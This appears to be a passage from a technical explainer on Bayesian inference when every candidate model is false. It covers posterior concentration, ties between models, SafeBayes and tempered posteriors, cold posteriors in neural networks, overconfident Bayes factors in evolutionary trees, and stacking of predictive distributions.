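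A Bayesian who believes the model can fairly reply that credible intervals express belief and are not meant to have any particular success rate over repeated samples. But when every hypothesis is false, a 95% probability that the parameter lies in some range cannot be the probability that the true hypothesis lies there. The optimization view interprets it as part of the best compromise between fit and the prior, which implies nothing about how often the interval will be right. A statistician who needs a claim about that can build an interval from the sandwich covariance instead. Jewson also describes ways of altering the likelihood so that the posterior itself has the right width in large samples.

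The 2012 theorem assumes that the closest model is unique, that the likelihood changes smoothly with the parameters, that V is not zero, and that the prior has positive density around the closest model. It also requires the posterior to concentrate there at a rate of 1/√n. Later work has relaxed several of these conditions. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) drops the rate requirement, and *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) covers models for which the original conditions were too strong, including some with dependent observations. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) replaces the technical smoothness conditions with the assumption that the log-likelihood and the log of the prior are concave, which roughly means that each has a single peak and curves downwards everywhere.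 These results establish the posterior's shape for more models, but they do not correct its width.

### When two models tie

Uniqueness is the assumption that the fair coin violates, because the learner's two hypotheses tie. The log odds of the 3/4 hypothesis are then

(heads − tails) × ln 3

which is a random walk that moves up or down by about 1.1 at each flip. Random walks wander away from zero, so the learner becomes more and more certain even though the data favour neither hypothesis. One of the two has over 99% of the posterior whenever the lead of heads or tails is at least five. After 100 flips the probability of this is about 0.62, and after 10,000 flips it is 0.96.

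The favoured hypothesis still changes, on average about 40 times in the first 10,000 flips and about 400 times in the first million. The changes go on forever but become rarer, so a learner that looked only at its recent history would usually see a stable and nearly certain belief. The blog post *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) calls this Berk's paradox. Over many repetitions, each model is favoured half the time, but the posterior in any one repetition shows little sign of this symmetry.

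Bunke and Milhaud found the same behaviour in a class with a continuous range of hypotheses. In one version of their example, each hypothesis is a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1 + θ², while the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. The closest models then have means of −1 and 1. As data accumulate, the posterior at some point comes close to every possible division of belief between these two models, so the posterior mean wanders over the whole range from −1 to 1 forever. In the long run, the maximum-likelihood estimate is always near −1 or 1, so it is always close to one of the closest models.

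Kleijn and van der Vaart regard ties as somewhat artificial, and exact ties do usually depend on a symmetry, but near ties cause much the same trouble for a long time. If the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, the 3/4 hypothesis is closer to the truth, and the posterior must eventually concentrate on it. But after 10,000 flips, heads are expected to lead by only 20, while chance typically moves the lead by about 100, so the worse hypothesis is ahead about 42% of the time. After 250,000 flips it is still ahead about 16% of the time, and when it is ahead the posterior usually gives it odds of more than a billion to one. Convergence theorems do not rule this out, because they do not specify how many observations a particular problem needs.

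### Closest by what measure

A posterior that has settled on the model closest in KL divergence may still be of little use, because that model may be wrong about the quantity that matters. The learner that assumed a variance of 1 when the variance was 4 will eventually know the mean almost exactly. But it will also believe that about one observation in 16,000 lies more than 4 units from the mean, when in fact one in 22 does. An engineer could safely use this model to estimate the average load on a bridge, but not the chance of an extreme load.

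Log loss also makes the closest model sensitive to rare observations, because the loss grows without limit as the forecast probability approaches zero. Suppose 99% of the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 1% are recording errors with a value of 100. Among normal distributions with variance 1, the closest to this mixture has a mean of 1. With enough data, the posterior will assign almost no probability to means near 0, where 99% of the data are centred. Jewson notes that removing one outlier, or slightly changing the tails of the model, can lead to very different conclusions.

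The traditional Bayesian remedy is a model with heavier tails, such as Student's t-distribution, which gives extreme values more probability and would keep the estimate near 0. A more recent remedy replaces log loss in the optimization formula with a loss that outliers affect less. This changes which model counts as closest. Unlike log loss, the new loss has no natural scale, so the user has to calibrate it. Doubling the loss leaves its best model unchanged but makes the posterior more concentrated.

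Whether either remedy helps depends on what the learner wants to know. If the values of 100 are genuine insurance claims and the learner wants the average claim, then 1 is the right answer and 0 would be ruinous. Bunke and Milhaud point out that for exponential models, the closest member always matches the true average of the statistic the model is built on. For a normal model with known variance, that average is the mean. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove a similar result for regression, in which a learner estimates how the average of one quantity depends on another. Under their conditions, a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors will still recover the true relation. In such cases the false part of the model does not affect the part the learner needs, so ordinary updating finds the right answer without a true hypothesis.

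## Slowing the update with SafeBayes and tempered posteriors

Kleijn and van der Vaart's regression result describes the posterior once it has settled, which can take a very long time. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen constructed a simple regression problem in which ordinary Bayesian updating first moves away from the best model, even though the prior favours that model. To remedy this, they propose giving each observation less weight than Bayes' rule does.

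### Easy data that make the predictions worse

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) describes a learner that predicts a number y from a number x. A fair coin flip determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1/20. On tails, the point is (0, 0). The best prediction of y is therefore 0 for every x.

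The learner considers 51 nested models, from a constant up to a polynomial of degree 50. Each model adds normal noise with an unknown variance that is the same for every x. The equal variance is the only false assumption, since the real noise is zero at half the points. The closest distribution in the class is the constant 0 with a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 1/20 and 0. It also makes the best predictions by squared error, and its variance equals its average squared error. It belongs to the simplest of the 51 models, which has about 56% of the prior weight.

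As data accumulated, the posterior nevertheless moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree. After 100 points, its average curve was bending to follow the noise. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the fifty or so points at (0, 0), ordinary Bayes did very well on the remaining noisy points. The removed points lie exactly on the correct line, unlike the outliers that mislead a normal model.

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment replaces the polynomials with 50 independent inputs, of which only the first four affect y. Half the points again have every value equal to zero. The lowest achievable expected squared error is 1/40, or 0.025. In the supplementary material, they report that the error of ordinary Bayes, averaged over time, was about three times this minimum until the sample reached 100. The learner also predicted smaller errors than it made. It then recovered slowly, and much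 more slowly with 100 inputs instead of 50. When the noise really was constant, the additional inputs made almost no difference.

These results suggest that with infinitely many inputs the learner would never recover, but a finite experiment cannot prove this. Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2007 that permanent failure is possible in a more artificial classification problem. In that problem, the posterior never concentrates around the unique closest model, even though the prior gives that model positive weight.

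Grünwald and van Ommen concede that they chose their main example "evilly". The effect shrinks, but does not disappear, if the easy points have a little noise. A prior that follows a standard recommendation works when half the points are easy but fails when the share is somewhat higher. The longer first version, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), reports that several standard ways of selecting a model, including cross-validation, also have serious problems with these data. In a preliminary study, Rianne de Heide found the same overfitting in real measurements of daily temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London.

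### How bad models can forecast well together

An average of wrong hypotheses can be closer to the truth than any one of them, as with the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" when some mixture of hypotheses has a smaller KL divergence from the truth than the closest single hypothesis does, and "benign" otherwise. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the 1/4 and 3/4 hypotheses are benignly misspecified, because putting any weight on 1/4 moves the forecast further from 90%. Misspecification is always benign if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members.

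The regression class is not convex, even though the average of two polynomials is another polynomial. Its hypotheses are probability distributions for y, and a mixture of two normal distributions is generally not normal. The mixture may have two peaks, and its variance may depend on x even though no single hypothesis allows that.

Half of the observations are at x = 0 with y exactly 0, so halving a forecast's standard deviation there reduces its log loss by about 0.69 nats on each of them. A single hypothesis can only do this by becoming equally narrow everywhere, which raises its loss where the data are noisy. A mixture of wiggly polynomials avoids this problem. The curves are poor hypotheses individually, but they all pass close to (0, 0) and disagree elsewhere, so their combined forecast is narrow at 0 and wide away from it, much like the true distribution.

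A bound due to Andrew Barron (1998) explains why Bayes' rule tolerates this. It holds for independent draws even if every hypothesis is false, and it rests on the same argument as the guarantee for the Solomonoff prior. In the regression problem it takes the form

Σ E[KL(p‖forecastᵢ) − KL(p‖closest model)] ≤ (k/2) ln n + constant

where forecastᵢ is the posterior predictive for observation i and k is the number of parameters in the smallest model that contains the closest distribution. In the main experiment k is 6, so after 100 observations the logarithmic term is about 14 nats. The posterior predictive therefore cannot do much worse than the closest model in total log loss.

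The bound can hold because the posterior concentrates near the closest model, or because many terms in the sum are negative, which happens when a mixture of distant hypotheses forecasts better than the closest model. Grünwald and van Ommen call this second case hypercompression, since a forecaster with a lower log loss can encode the data in fewer bits. If the prior gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of the closest model, the posterior can fail to concentrate there only when a mixture of distant hypotheses forecasts at least about as well as that model.

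Hypercompression is also a warning sign. If the learner's model and prior are right, the probability that its forecasts beat a hypothesis drawn from the prior by K nats or more is at most e^(−K). In one run of the main experiment, the learner was more than 30 nats ahead of the best single hypothesis after about 90 observations. Had its model and prior been right, the chance of such a lead would have been less than one in ten trillion.

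A low log loss did not lead to accurate predictions of y. For any single hypothesis with noise variance σ²,

expected log loss = (expected squared error) / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

so for a given variance the hypothesis with the lower log loss also has the lower squared error. The formula does not apply to mixtures. The learner's forecast earned its low log loss by being narrow at x = 0, while the centre of the forecast was wrong elsewhere. Grünwald and van Ommen accordingly say that ordinary Bayes is fine for anyone who only wants forecasts with a low log loss. Their complaint concerns people who use the posterior for something else, such as predicting the average of y or finding out which inputs matter.

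### Why a smaller learning rate can help

A tempered posterior, also called a power or fractional posterior, raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

P_η(h | data) ∝ P(h) × P(data | h)^η

Each observation changes the log odds between two hypotheses by η times the amount it would under ordinary Bayes. With η = 1/2, two identical observations change the log odds as much as one would under ordinary Bayes. Ordinary Bayes is the case η = 1, and at η = 0 the learner keeps its prior.

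Slower learning might seem only to delay the same mistake. Grünwald and van Ommen show why it can prevent it, by treating the tempered posterior as an ordinary posterior for a different class. Let p be the true distribution and h* the closest hypothesis. Replace every hypothesis h with

h′(x) = p(x) × [h(x) / h*(x)]^η

For h = h* the ratio is 1, so h′ is the truth and the new class is well specified. Applying Bayes' rule to this class gives the tempered posterior, because p(x) and h*(x) are the same for every hypothesis and cancel. The learner can therefore calculate the tempered posterior without knowing p, which it would need to write down the new class.

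The argument requires each h′ to be a genuine probability distribution. Its total probability must not exceed 1 (if it is less than 1, the remainder can go to an imaginary outcome that never happens). Whether this holds depends on η. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, h* is the 3/4 hypothesis, and the total for the 1/4 hypothesis is

0.6 × (1/3)^η + 0.4 × 3^η

At η = 1 this comes to 1.4, above the limit of 1. It stays within the limit for rates up to about 0.37. For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time the threshold is 2, so ordinary Bayes, which uses η = 1, is already slow enough. For a fair coin no positive rate works, because the two hypotheses tie. Tempering then shrinks the learner's swings between them at any given time but does not end them.

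Learning can still succeed when η exceeds the threshold. The learner facing the 60% coin, for example, still settles on the 3/4 hypothesis at η = 1. Below the threshold, the posterior concentrates even in large classes if the prior puts enough weight near the closest model, so Kleijn and van der Vaart's condition on the size of the class is unnecessary.

Grünwald and Nishant Mehta turned this into an explicit bound, which de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues apply to a wider family of models in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2020). For a learning rate η below the threshold η̄, the posterior's expected distance from the closest model is at most η/(η̄ − η) times a term that measures the complexity of the class. The factor equals 1 at half the threshold and grows without limit as η approaches η̄. De Heide and colleagues prove that a positive threshold exists for many standard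 regression models as long as extreme values of y are exponentially rare. Setting η far below the threshold slows learning, since halving the rate roughly doubles the number of observations needed.

### How SafeBayes chooses the rate

The threshold depends on the true distribution, so the learner has to estimate a good rate from the data. The obvious Bayesian approach, choosing the rate whose forecasts would have had the lowest total log loss so far, fails badly in the regression problem. It favours rates near 1, because hypercompression makes the log loss low there.

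Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm changes how the learner scores itself. Suppose the tempered posterior gives hypothesis h the weight w(h) just before the learner sees x. The two scores are

ordinary Bayes: −ln [Σ w(h) h(x)]

SafeBayes: Σ w(h) [−ln h(x)]

The ordinary score is the log loss of the averaged forecast. The SafeBayes score is the posterior-weighted average of the hypotheses' own log losses, which is the learner's expected loss if it drew one hypothesis from the posterior and forecast with that alone. With equal weights on the 1/4 and 3/4 coins, the ordinary score is 0.693 nats per flip and the SafeBayes score is 0.837. Errors that cancel in the averaged forecast still raise the SafeBayes score, so it is low only when most of the weight is on hypotheses that forecast well individually.

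The algorithm tests each rate in a list, and the experiments used 25 rates from 1 down to 1/256. For each rate, it goes through the data in order. At each step it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, scores it on the next one, and adds the score to that rate's running total. It then selects the rate with the lowest total. A variant instead scores the single hypothesis whose parameters equal the posterior averages.

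On the polynomial data, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and its curve stayed close to zero. In the main experiment, both versions of SafeBayes quickly found the model with four inputs. They needed about twice as many observations as when the noise was constant, which is as good as one could expect because half the observations carried almost no information. With constant noise, they did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. The variant usually predicted better but was underconfident, while the original was better at estimating its own errors.

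Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the sandwich covariance would correct only the width of the posterior. It would leave the posterior mean, and so the bad predictions, unchanged. Tempering gives the prior more influence, which can move the posterior to a quite different curve when the class has many parameters.

The lasso, a popular method whose prior favours coefficients near zero, avoided the original failure without tempering. But de Heide and colleagues made it fail on 50 data points by using sine and cosine waves instead of polynomials, and a learning rate of 0.25 fixed the problem. They also report that tempering substantially outperformed ordinary Bayes on two real data sets.

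*Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) applied a version of SafeBayes to models that place the members of a network at points in space and make links more likely between nearby members. The method selected a learning rate below 1 for every real network tested. However, Grünwald and van Ommen found that in one regression experiment SafeBayes usually selected 1/2 or 1/4 even when both the model and the prior were correct, with little effect on the predictions. A low rate is therefore evidence of harmful misspecification mainly when accuracy also clearly improves.

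The theory of SafeBayes is also less complete than that of tempering at a known rate. Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes finds the closest model if no observation can favour one hypothesis over another by more than some fixed factor. Normal distributions violate this condition. The proof also applies to an average of all the posteriors so far, rather than to the latest one. Grünwald and van Ommen suspected that neither restriction was essential, but listed proving this as an open problem. They add that the rate SafeBayes selects generally depends on the order of the data, even when that order is irrelevant.

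### Other reasons to temper

Tempering can also correct the width of credible intervals. The previous section's normal model, which assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4, gives intervals for the mean that are too narrow. At rate η, the posterior variance is 1/(ηn). Setting η = 1/4 raises it to 4/n, which is the variance of the sample mean, so the 95% intervals have the right coverage. De Heide and colleagues prove that 1/4 is also the threshold η̄ for this problem, because the threshold for a normal model with a fixed variance is the assumed variance divided by the true one. If the true variance were 1/4, the right rate would be 4, and the learner should update faster than under Bayes' rule.

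Jewson notes that one rate cannot usually correct every interval. If a model fixes the variance at 1 for two independent quantities whose true variances are 4 and 1/4, the first needs η = 1/4 and the second needs η = 4. Tempering also does not correct the forecast of the next observation, because every hypothesis still has a variance of 1. With plenty of data, a 95% interval for the next observation of the first quantity would contain it only about 67% of the time at any fixed rate.

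Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson arrived at a similar formula from a different starting point. Ordinary Bayes updates each hypothesis using the probability it assigns to the exact data. Their coarsened posterior uses the probability that the hypothesis would generate data close to those observed, which allows for a small error in the model. For a suitable definition of "close", the result is approximately a tempered posterior with η = a/(a + n), where the user chooses a to reflect how wrong the model might be. The total weight of the data, ηn, therefore never exceeds a. With a = 100, a million observations count for slightly less than 100, so the learner never becomes certain of any hypothesis. This suits someone who thinks the model is only roughly right, since a large sample would otherwise expose even its smallest errors.

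Gibbs posteriors also generalize the previous section's remedy for outliers by replacing log loss with whatever loss the user cares about. They weight each hypothesis by its prior times e^(−η × total loss). For example, a forecaster penalized in proportion to the size of each error should predict the median rather than the mean. No learning rate will turn a posterior for the mean of a skewed distribution into one for its median, but a Gibbs posterior built on absolute error can find the median. It may then be wrong about the mean, and Grünwald and van Ommen know of no general way to make one posterior serve several unrelated purposes.

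### Whether tempering changes predictions

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) tested how much the rate affects forecasts. They fitted a normal distribution with an unknown mean to 1,000 simulated data sets, using rates from 0.01 to 100. Except at very low rates, the forecasts were almost equally far from the truth. They then proved that, even when the model is wrong, the forecasts for all rates between any two positive limits converge to the one obtained by plugging in the maximum-likelihood estimate.

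The normal model with an assumed variance of 1 shows why. Ignoring the prior's influence, the forecast for the next observation has variance 1 + 1/(ηn). With 1,000 observations, this is 1.001 at η = 1 and 1.004 at η = 1/4. The tempered posterior has four times the variance, but nearly all the uncertainty about the next observation comes from the noise.

This result is compatible with Grünwald and van Ommen's finding that their learner predicted far better with a smaller rate, because McLatchie and colleagues assume that the posterior has already concentrated around the closest model. In the regression problem, the posterior had not concentrated after 100 observations, and the class had 50 inputs or polynomial terms with which to fit the noise. McLatchie and colleagues' theorem implies that the advantage of tempering should fade once the posterior concentrates, and ordinary Bayes did eventually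 recover in the experiments. The theorem gives no general sample size at which this happens, and the regression experiments show that it depends heavily on the size of the class.

McLatchie and colleagues accept that tempering can help in small samples. When they estimated a coin's bias, the rate η still affected the forecasts with as many as 100 flips. A learner that sees only tails in a short run and uses the maximum-likelihood estimate gives heads a probability of zero, and any finite rate with a sensible prior would do better. Their result also applies only to forecasts, not to parameter intervals, whose width depends on η at every sample size.

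The case for tempering is therefore strongest when the class is large relative to the data, the misspecification is bad, and the learner needs something other than a low log loss. If the sample is large and the model has few parameters, tempering mainly changes the stated uncertainty. Improving the model may be better than tempering. A regression model that allowed the noise to depend on x would remove the problem in Grünwald and van Ommen's example, and they suggest looking for such an improvement when the SafeBayes rate is very low.

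### Choosing the rate from data

Statisticians have proposed many other ways to set the rate. Some choose it so that the expected information gain from one observation matches what it would be if the model were right. Others use bootstrapping, which refits the model to reweighted or resampled versions of the data. Still others search for the rate at which credible intervals have the right coverage. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) observes that these methods have different goals, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. Wu and Martin compared several of them in 2023. According to *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026), they found that none deals with severe misspecification in every case, though the method that targets coverage tended to achieve it.

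Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, examined how the selected rate changes as the sample grows. They simulated a linear regression with three inputs and fitted a model that omitted one of them, using 100, 1,000 and 5,000 observations. SafeBayes selected rates that settled near a constant, while cross-validation of the posterior's log loss selected rates that shrank roughly as 1/n. When the omitted input had no effect, so that the model was right, cross-validation chose an effectively infinite rate in about half of the large samples. This amounts to ignoring the prior and using the maximum-likelihood estimate. McLatchie and colleagues had seen similar jumps. When the rate hardly affects the forecasts, a method that selects it by comparing forecasts can choose an extreme value by chance.

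Ray and colleagues also worked out how quickly the learning rate η can safely shrink as the sample size n grows. If ηn grows without limit, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate, but the prior pulls its mean away from that estimate by order 1/(ηn). The estimate's sampling error is of order 1/√n, so η has to shrink more slowly than 1/√n for the pull to become negligible in comparison.

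Suppose a learner has 10,000 observations with variance 1 and a sample mean of 1, and its prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The standard error is 0.01. At η = 1/4, the prior shifts the posterior mean by 0.0004, which is harmless. At η = 0.01, which is 1/√n, the shift is 0.0099, about as large as the standard error. At η = 0.0001, which is 1/n, the posterior mean is 0.5, halfway between the prior mean and the sample mean.

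The rates that SafeBayes chose in these simulations avoided this danger by a wide margin. Ray and colleagues also applied it to models of the wages of 28,155 men in a 1988 US census survey, some of which left out variables known to matter. SafeBayes overwhelmingly chose rates close to 1. This fits the account above, since the models had at most five coefficients and the subsamples had up to 5,000 observations. Their theorems all assume a fixed number of parameters, so they don't cover classes that grow with the data, where SafeBayes can help most.

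In some standard problems, another method can't use the data to choose between learning rates. Zafar and Nicholls (2024) proposed using the smallest rate at which the model passes a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) analyses this method for linear regression with normal noise. If the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, tempering widens the posterior for the coefficients but leaves its centre at the least-squares fit. The check compares the residuals around that fit with the noise in the simulated data, and neither depends on η, so either every rate passes or every rate fails.

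If the noise variance is unknown and has the usual uninformative prior, the result of the check depends on η, the sample size and the number of coefficients but not on the data, so one could work out the selected rate before collecting any. It is typically the smallest on the list. In Le's simulations with 80 observations, this rate was 0.1, and intervals meant to contain 90% of new observations contained 97% to 99% of them and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those of ordinary Bayes.

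Le's proof applies to one selection method and a narrow family of models. It does not undermine Zafar and Nicholls's application, a complex model of how word meanings change. Nor does it cover SafeBayes, which scores each rate on observations that the posterior has not yet used. But it shows that a method can return a plausible rate that carries no information about the misspecification.

### Cold posteriors in neural networks

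For a time, neural networks seemed to work better with the opposite correction. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of a single setting. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that such networks classified images better when the posterior was more concentrated than Bayes' rule prescribes. They concentrated it by raising the prior as well as the likelihood to a power above 1. They called the improvement the cold posterior effect because in physics, a system at low temperature stays close to its lowest-energy states.

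Later work traced much of the effect to the training data. Laurence Aitchison argued in 2021 that curators of image datasets tend to keep pictures with clear labels, so the labels are less noisy than the model assumes. This resembles the normal example with a true variance of 1/4, where the right rate is 4. In the same year, Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior with a method that was far more exact but took far more computation. They found that the effect largely disappeared when they stopped training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images. The usual likelihood does not correctly account for such copies, which are not independent observations.

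The theorem of McLatchie and colleagues requires the posterior to concentrate around a single setting of the parameters. It does not cover neural networks, where many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour and the posterior does not concentrate around any one of them.

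## Comparing and combining wrong models by their predictions

Tempering changes how quickly a learner comes to favour one hypothesis, but the posterior weights still represent how plausible it is that each hypothesis generated the data. Many statisticians consider this the wrong thing to measure when they already know that every candidate is false, and instead evaluate how well the models forecast, separately or in combination.

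### Three relations between the models and the truth

José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three situations in their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*. A problem is M-closed if one of the candidate models is true, although nobody knows which. It is M-complete if the true model is not among the candidates but the analyst could write it down, and uses simpler models because they are easier to compute or explain. For example, an engineer might replace a slow, trusted simulation with quick approximations. A problem is M-open if the analyst knows that no candidate is true and cannot write down the true model, for lack of time, knowledge or computing power. An economist choosing among models of inflation has this kind of problem.

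Bayesian model averaging means forecasting with the posterior predictive when the hypotheses are whole models. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) argues that this suits only M-closed problems, because in M-complete and M-open problems the posterior weight settles on the closest model even if a combination would forecast better.

The weights depend on the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the data. If a model has adjustable parameters, its probability for the data is an average over their possible values, weighted by the prior. This makes the Bayes factor sensitive to choices of prior that hardly affect the fitted model. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate lies between −1 and 1 and whose prior is normal with a standard deviation of 10. Raising the standard deviation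 to 100 leaves the estimate almost unchanged but divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10.

### Near certainty about evolutionary trees

Biologists use Bayesian model comparison to infer evolutionary trees from DNA. The first such calculation, on 739 DNA sites from great apes, gave one tree a probability of 0.9999. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) reports that biologists now commonly state these probabilities only when they are below 100%, because most are 100%. Some of those 100% probabilities must be spurious, because proteins and the DNA that encodes them can yield conflicting trees for the same species.

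Yang and Zhu attribute much of this to the instability seen with the fair coin. When two models are equally good, the result depends on whether their best versions make the same forecasts. Suppose a weighing scale is unbiased, but one model assumes a negative bias and the other a positive bias, each of unknown size. The best version of each model has a bias of practically zero, so their forecasts are almost the same. If the assumed precision is right, the posterior probability of either model then varies between datasets like a random number between 0 and 1, however large the datasets are. But if the two best versions are equally wrong and make different forecasts, one model or the other gets nearly all the probability, as with the coin.

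Yang and Zhu illustrate a near tie with a fair coin and two hypotheses, which put the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6. The first is closer to the truth, but after 1,000 flips the second has a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. The second hypothesis passes 99% in more than 1% of datasets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 flips.

The same pattern appeared in simulated DNA from four species. Some sites mutated faster than others, but the models assumed one rate for all of them, so even the true tree was wrong as a statistical model, though less wrong than its rivals. A rival tree got a probability above 99% in 3.8% of datasets with 1,000 sites and in 16.6% of datasets with 10,000 sites. Still more data could eventually make these confident mistakes rarer.

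A Bayesian can blame the user for leaving out the true model, and argue that checking whether a fitted model can reproduce the data would expose the problem. Yang and Zhu think this position may be legitimate, but they regard extreme sensitivity to the model as undesirable in any method, and biologists have already spent three decades refining their models of DNA evolution. When the species in a simulation all split at once, adding a tree with that shape to the candidates removes the paradox, just as adding the fair coin would. However, such trees may be biologically implausible, and the results depend heavily on their prior weight.

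*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much the log of the Bayes factor varies between datasets from the same source. For two linear regressions with the same noise level, the variance is large when their best fits differ widely, when each has many parameters that the other lacks, and when both underestimate the noise. For the coin, moving the two hypotheses closer together, from chances of heads of 1/4 and 3/4 to 0.4 and 0.6, raises the lead needed for 99% confidence from five heads to twelve. How wrong the models are doesn't directly affect the variance, but very wrong models can differ more from each other.

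Oelrich and colleagues also re-examined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model, in which one version had a posterior probability of 99%. They resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resamples one version exceeded 99%, but five different versions did so across those resamples. In a brain-imaging study of 25 people listening to speech, the posterior probability that the signal entered the network through one particular region was effectively 100%. Some resamples of the participants gave equally conclusive evidence for a different region.

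### Scoring forecasts of data the model has not seen

A model's probability for the data is also a record of its forecasts, because

ln P(y | M) = Σ ln P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, M)

The earliest forecasts in this sum rest almost entirely on the prior. In the example with the widened prior, nearly all of the tenfold penalty comes from the first forecast. Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids this by forecasting each observation from all the others:

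Σ ln P(yᵢ | all observations except yᵢ, M)

Every forecast now uses almost the full dataset, so a vague prior does little harm. The exact method requires fitting the model once for every observation. Yao and colleagues instead fit it once and reweight the result to remove each observation's influence in turn. They smooth the largest weights, which would otherwise make the calculation unstable, and refit the model only for observations where a diagnostic shows that the approximation is poor.

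Cross-validation alone does not help the coin learner. Its two hypotheses have no parameters to fit, so the probability each assigns to a flip does not depend on the other flips, and the leave-one-out score equals the ordinary log likelihood. Weighting the hypotheses in proportion to e^score, a common way to convert such scores into weights, gives the Bayesian posterior again.

Differences between scores are also noisy. After 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the hypothesis 0.42 has an expected advantage of 7.4 nats over the hypothesis 0.6, but the standard deviation of the difference is 11.5 nats, so the worse hypothesis scores better in about a quarter of samples. The analyst can estimate this noise from the scores of the individual observations, and can decline to pick a winner when the difference is small relative to the noise. Yao and colleagues account for the noise by randomly reweighting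 the observations many times and averaging the resulting model weights, which keeps those weights further from 0 and 1. When no candidate was true, this method forecast better than the version that ignores the noise, but not as well as stacking.

### Choosing the weights for the combination

Stacking scores the combined forecast instead of scoring the models one at a time. David Wolpert introduced it in 1992 for single-number predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions. The weights w₁, …, w_K are those that maximize

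(1/n) Σᵢ ln [Σₖ wₖ P(yᵢ | all observations except yᵢ, Mₖ)]

with every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σ wₖ = 1. The constraint ensures that the combination is itself a probability distribution.

For the coin, let w be the weight on the 3/4 hypothesis. The combined forecast for heads is then 1/4 + w/2. The score is highest when this equals the observed proportion of heads, f, so

w = 2f − 1/2

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. With a fair coin, f approaches 1/2. Each hypothesis therefore gets a weight of 1/2 in the long run, and the forecast approaches the true 1/2. Neither hypothesis makes this forecast, and the Bayesian learner makes it only when heads and tails are exactly tied. The probability of a tie is 8% after 100 flips and 0.8% after 10,000.

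Suppose that 55 of the first 100 flips are heads. Stacking gives the 3/4 hypothesis a weight of 0.6 and forecasts heads with probability 55%. The Bayesian odds for that hypothesis are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to one, so the Bayesian forecast is 75%. On further flips of the fair coin, the expected log loss per flip is 0.005 nats higher for the stacked forecast than for the true probability, and 0.144 nats higher for the Bayesian forecast. But stacking cannot forecast outside the range of its hypotheses. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, stacking puts all the weight on 3/4 and does no better than Bayes' rule.

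Yao and colleagues tested stacking on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, using eight candidate normal distributions with the same variance and integer means from 1 to 8. Bayesian model averaging converged on the candidate with mean 3, whose KL divergence from the truth is 0.08 nats. Stacking mixed several candidates and predicted better except in extremely small samples. For example, giving 60% of the weight to mean 3 and 40% to mean 4 reduces the divergence to about 0.01. No mixture reduces it to zero, because mixing candidates with different means always gives a variance above 1.

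In another experiment, 15 variables each had a weak effect on the outcome, but each of the 15 candidate regressions used only one variable. Stacking gave the best forecasts for samples of 5 to 200 observations. When the candidates instead used the first variable, the first two, and so on up to all 15, the largest model was true. Nearly every method found it in the larger samples, except the two based on Bayes factors, which failed because of the priors on the coefficients. Bayes' rule would find the true model with enough data, so this result is evidence only about moderate samples. Stacking was unstable in very small samples. Yao and colleagues found that the leave-one-out approximation was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

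### What the weights mean

A learner can give the 3/4 hypothesis a stacking weight of 0.6 while knowing that it is false, so the weight is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Stacking weights can also lead to different predictions than beliefs do. If a fair coin is modeled by two hypotheses, which give heads probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, equal weights produce a stacked forecast of 1/2. A learner who uses this forecast for each flip gives two heads in a row the correct probability of 1/4, whereas one who believes each hypothesis with probability 1/2 gives it 5/16.

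A good model can get a low weight in stacking if another model already makes similar predictions. Yao and colleagues also combined eight models of whether 3,020 households in Bangladesh would stop using wells contaminated with arsenic. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible model and 0.09 to the simplest one, which is a special case of the flexible model. The simple model got some weight because it slightly flattened a dubious fluctuation in the flexible model's forecasts for households very close to a safe well. Redundant models therefore do little harm to stacked forecasts. When Yao and colleagues added more and more copies of the normal distribution with mean 4, the forecasts from Bayesian model averaging got worse, but the stacked forecasts stayed the same.

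Stacking has a Bayesian justification in M-complete problems. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that, as data accumulate, stacking converges to the prediction that an analyst with a full model of the truth would choose if limited to combinations of the simpler candidates. The weights are part of the analyst's decision, while the full model represents the analyst's beliefs. The proof does not carry over to M-open problems because they have no full model with which to define the convergence.

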